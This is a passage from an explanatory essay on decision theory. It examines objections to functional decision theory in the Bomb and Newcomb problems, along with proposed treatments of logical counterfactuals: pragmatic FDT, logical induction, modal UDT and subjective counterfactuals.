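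It is also unclear what else the agent should hold fixed. Suppose an agent will face Bomb and also a second room with the same boxes, where the predictor fails 1 time in 100. If L, the loss from burning, is $10 million, the best policy is to take Left in Bomb and Right in the second room. But if supposing that the agent takes Left in Bomb means supposing that it takes Left in the second room too, Left has an expected cost of about $100,000 over both rooms, and Right costs about $199. FDT would then recommend Right in Bomb because of a choice in a different problem. Schwarz warns that FDT will sometimes give this kind of advice unless the agent can hold its other outputs fixed.

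In the transparent Newcomb problem, Yudkowsky and Soares's FDT graph has one node for the agent's response to a full box and another for its response to an empty one, and the agent alters only one of them. Yudkowsky and Soares stipulate that the two responses can vary separately. But a single program produces both, and nothing in the theory determines whether changing one would leave the other unchanged.

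### Do two processes run the same algorithm?

Suppose a foreign calculator shows a minus sign exactly when ours would not. If the sign means the same thing there as here, the foreign calculator adds two numbers and then reverses the sign of the answer, which is a different algorithm from ours. If people there use the minus sign to mark positive numbers, the algorithm is the same and only the notation differs. MacAskill thinks there are just two physical processes, and no further fact about which algorithm they run. If so, there is also no fact about whether the predictor in Newcomb's problem ran the agent's algorithm, and FDT's advice depends on an arbitrary choice of interpretation.

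He adds that, on most accounts of physical computation, a process runs many algorithms at once. If part of the US economy happened to correspond to FDT's algorithm, supposing that the algorithm had a different output would mean supposing a different economy.

MacAskill's other examples concern predictors who do not model the person choosing. In one, Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, and the predictor looks only at nationality. FDT seems to treat this as a correlation and take both boxes. MacAskill thinks this undermines the theory, since the case for taking one box never seemed to depend on the predictor's method. Demski suggested to him that FDT's supporters could accept the result. MacAskill also imagines turning a gene-like cause into a predictor by small steps. At some step FDT's advice must switch from two boxes to one, although hardly anything has changed.

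A proposal from July 2026, "pragmatic FDT", gives up on defining when two algorithms are the same. The agent instead follows four steps.

1. Work out what CDT recommends, and its expected utility.
2. Look for processes in the world that probably match the agent's own decision process, using ordinary tests.
3. For each match, find the policy that would be best if the other process followed it too. Weight this by the probability that the match is real, and otherwise assume that the world behaves as CDT says.
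4. Adopt the best policy found in this way if it beats CDT's recommendation. If none does, follow CDT.

Two functions f and g match if some reversible relabelling φ of inputs and outputs makes φ(f(x)) = g(φ(x)). The foreign calculator matches ours because we can leave the inputs alone and swap the signs of the outputs. With this definition, it no longer matters whether the two "really" run the same algorithm. To test for a match, the agent can compare source code, look for inputs on which the two processes diverge, or run randomised trials in case the predictor relies on something superficial. A simulation of the agent passes such tests, but a gene does not. Nobody has found a match with the economy that an agent could exploit.

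Weighting matches by their probability also makes MacAskill's switch less strange. As a cause becomes more like a predictor, the probability of a match rises, and the expected values of the two acts change gradually until one overtakes the other. Any theory that compares expected values has switches of this kind.

How sure the agent must be of the match depends on the stakes. In Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, taking one box is better by $979,000 if the match is real and worse by $1,000 if it isn't, so one box is the better choice if the probability of a match is above about 0.1%. In Bomb, Left saves about $100 if the match is real. If there is no match, and the bomb is there whatever the agent would do, Left costs L. If L is $10 million, the agent must be more than 99.999% sure of the match to take Left. The predictor is dead and nobody can test her simulation, so an agent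 who follows these steps would probably take Right unless the problem stipulates the match.

Pragmatic FDT therefore handles the calculators well, but it answers Schwarz's objection less well. In the third step, the agent still supposes that another process would have followed a policy that it did not follow. The agent does this within a fixed formal model and reasons no further, to avoid deriving a contradiction. This is sensible, but it doesn't explain what makes the supposition true.

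### Betting on unproved mathematics

Another approach starts from an agent's uncertainty about its own output before it has finished thinking. Ordinary probability theory does not allow for this uncertainty. Garrabrant and colleagues model it by treating a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a stock market.

Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price on day n is the probability the reasoner assigns to the statement that day. Meanwhile, a slow process proves one theorem after another. Traders buy and sell at the current prices, using strategies that a computer can work out in a reasonable time (technically, polynomial time). A reasoner is a "logical inductor" if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an algorithm can meet this condition.

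Suppose the reasoner priced each claim of the form "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 20 cents, for digits too distant to compute. About a tenth of the digits are 7s, so a trader could sell one share in each claim and gain 10 cents per share on average, indefinitely. A logical inductor must therefore learn to set the price near 10 cents. It learns other patterns in the same way, and its prices often settle long before proofs are found. The algorithm is far too slow to use in practice, and most of the guarantees hold only in the long run.

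The statements can also be about programs. *Math for AI safety* (2026) suggests using logical induction when an agent meets an unfamiliar program and has to estimate whether it will cooperate before finding a proof. An FDT agent could hold prices on its own output and calculate

P(the box is empty | F(bomb) = Left)

as a ratio of two prices. Some functional decision theorists hope for a version of FDT that conditions on logical facts like this, according to Yudkowsky and Soares, who say that they have no definition that works for false ones.

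Logical induction does not give "if my algorithm had chosen otherwise" a precise meaning. Once the background process refutes "F(bomb) = Left", the price of that statement goes to zero in the limit, and the conditional probability given that statement becomes 0/0. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore offer no guarantees about counterpossible questions. The reasoner still gives answers to them on any given day, but in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) say it is unclear whether these answers are any good.

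The ratio may be the wrong quantity even before the refutation. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski describes an "inferential" theory, in which an agent predicts an act's consequences by adding the act to what it knows and seeing what follows. Demski takes this to be the basic idea behind EDT. An agent that conditions a logical inductor on an output is reasoning this way, and it learns what the output would be evidence for. If it would return Left only after a malfunction, then conditioning on Left will make it expect a malfunction. Demski would add a separate "if" to the inductor's language to represent counterfactuals that might differ from these conditionals.

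Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, accepts plain conditional probabilities as counterfactuals. To try to keep them well defined, Hoang separates the part of an agent that forms beliefs from the part that decides, and assumes that the belief-forming part is never certain what the deciding part will do. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a framework for agents that model themselves as part of the world, likewise uses evidential conditionals and requires a "grain of uncertainty" about every act. It lists FDT as another candidate.

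In Hoang's version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor estimates the probability that the player will take one box, then fills the opaque box at random with that probability. If she has exactly the same information as the player, the player can work out her estimate, so their choice tells them nothing about the box and they should take both. If she knows far more than the player, their choice is evidence of what she knew, and they should take one box. So what the evidential "if" implies about the box depends on how much the predictor knows that the player doesn't. An FDT agent whose procedure determined the forecast would take one box even if they knew everything the predictor knew.

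Hoang also proves that such agents cannot always expect to choose well. Suppose there are ten boxes, and a predictor puts a prize in the first one that the agent thinks it has at most a 10% chance of choosing. The agent can work out which box that is, but still thinks it has at least a 90% chance of choosing a different one.

### What the axioms cannot refute

Modal UDT gives the agent's "if" a precise meaning without probabilities. It is the procedure from the last section that checks outcomes from best to worst and takes the first act that Peano arithmetic (PA) proves will lead to the outcome being checked. "Modal" refers to the logic of necessity and possibility, where "necessary" here means that PA can prove a statement and "possible" means that PA cannot refute it.

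Bomb with a perfect predictor is a small example. The possible outcomes, from best to worst, are paying nothing, paying $100 and burning. The predictor runs the agent's program on the input "there is a bomb in Left" and plants a bomb only if the program returns Right. For each outcome, the program considers Right before Left.

1. PA can prove that if the program returns Left, the agent pays nothing, and that if it returns Right, the agent pays $100.
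2. The program checks whether PA proves "if I return Right, I pay nothing". Given step 1, PA could prove this only by refuting "I return Right".
3. Suppose PA did refute it. The program would find the proof from step 2 and return Right, so PA would have proved something false. If PA proves only truths, it does not refute "I return Right".
4. The program goes on to "if I return Left, I pay nothing". PA proves this, so the program returns Left.

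The program never returns Right, but "I return Right" remains possible in the sense that PA cannot refute it. We can see that it is false because we trust PA to prove only truths, which PA cannot prove about itself. Relative to what PA can prove, the claim that the program would pay $100 if it returned Right is therefore not a counterpossible. To include a failure rate, we could list expected costs as the outcomes. PA would then prove that Left costs e × L and that Right costs slightly less than $100.

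The meaning of "possible" depends on the axioms. If we add the assumption that everything PA proves is true, the stronger system can refute "I return Right", and anything then follows from returning Right. The method works because the program uses a system too weak to prove what the program will do, and the method gives no sensible answer about acts that the axioms refute.

Demski calls modal UDT "proof-based EDT" because it adds an act to the axioms and derives what follows, as an EDT agent conditions on an act. Both kinds of agent refuse to cross Troll Bridge, and Demski takes this as evidence that the inferential theory is probably wrong.

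### Counterfactuals as personal opinions

Demski came to think, partly through Sam Eisenstat, that looking for the correct logical counterfactuals may have been a mistake. He compares this to probability theory, whose developers needed rules that anyone's probabilities should obey, such as that the probabilities of rain and no rain add up to 1, but did not need to know the right probability for every event. Likewise, an agent might be free to hold many different opinions about what would happen if its algorithm returned Left, as long as those opinions met certain conditions.

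One condition is that if A would be true if B were, and B is true, then A is true. An agent who is certain that the box would be empty if they took Left can test this by taking Left. If there is a bomb in the box, they were wrong. If they thought only that the box would *almost certainly* be empty, the bomb is strong evidence against their opinion but doesn't refute it. Agents can't test their opinions about acts they never take in this way. For example, of two players who always take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, one may believe that box B would still have been empty if they had taken only that box, while the other believes it would have been full, and experience refutes neither of them.

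Demski thinks this leaves too much freedom. Demski hoped to avoid both the bookmaker's bets and the trouble at Troll Bridge by finding rules that would make counterfactual and conditional expectations converge as the agent gains experience, without forcing them to be equal.

Even if somebody found such rules, they would not lead an agent to take Left in Bomb. An agent that sees a bomb and takes Left burns, so counterfactual expectations that matched the conditional ones would also predict burning. Demski says none of these proposals deals with problems like the counterfactual mugging. An agent with subjective counterfactuals would take Left only if it also evaluated its policy by the probabilities it held before looking.

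### Bomb without a counterpossible

In his comments on MacAskill's essay, Demski says that UDT makes perfect sense for single-player games and captures much of what FDT's supporters want without logical counterfactuals. Bomb is a single-player game if we draw it as the tree described earlier, in which the simulation and the real agent make the same choice. We can then compare the two strategies and get the same expected costs as FDT's calculation, without supposing that a computation returns something it does not.

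Someone still has to decide whether the tree treats the simulation's choice and the agent's choice as one choice or two. If they are separate, the best plan is for the simulation to take Left and for the agent to take Right if there is a bomb anyway, which has an expected cost of only e × $100. Left is the best response to a bomb only if a single choice settles both. Choosing the right tree therefore still requires deciding whether the two processes run the same algorithm. MacAskill largely settles this for Bomb by stipulating that the predictor simulated the agent and almost never fails. For the predictor who looks only at nationality, the choices are separate.

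We can compare the readings of "if" by asking what an agent should do under each one when it sees a bomb, the simulation saw one too, and the forecast is already complete.

| What the agent supposes | Judged before looking | Judged with the bomb held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| I take Left, and the forecast stays as it is | Right | Right |
| I learn that I have the policy of taking Left | Left | Right |
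| I am the kind of agent who takes Left | Left | Right |
| My procedure returns Left | Left | Right |

Only the last row involves a counterpossible. In the two rows above it, ordinary suppositions are enough to favor Left if the agent judges the policy before looking. If the bomb is held fixed, Right is the better choice in all four rows. A precise theory of logical counterfactuals would therefore not persuade MacAskill to take Left, because he objects to ignoring the bomb. He also can't refute the case for Left by showing that no such theory exists.

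Demski adds that the tree does not help with multiplayer games or with agents who are uncertain about logical facts. For example, no single-player tree describes the situation of the two species with the same decision theory, because neither has examined the other. An agent who wants to know what the aliens would do if the shared procedure had a different output still needs an answer to the counterpossible question.
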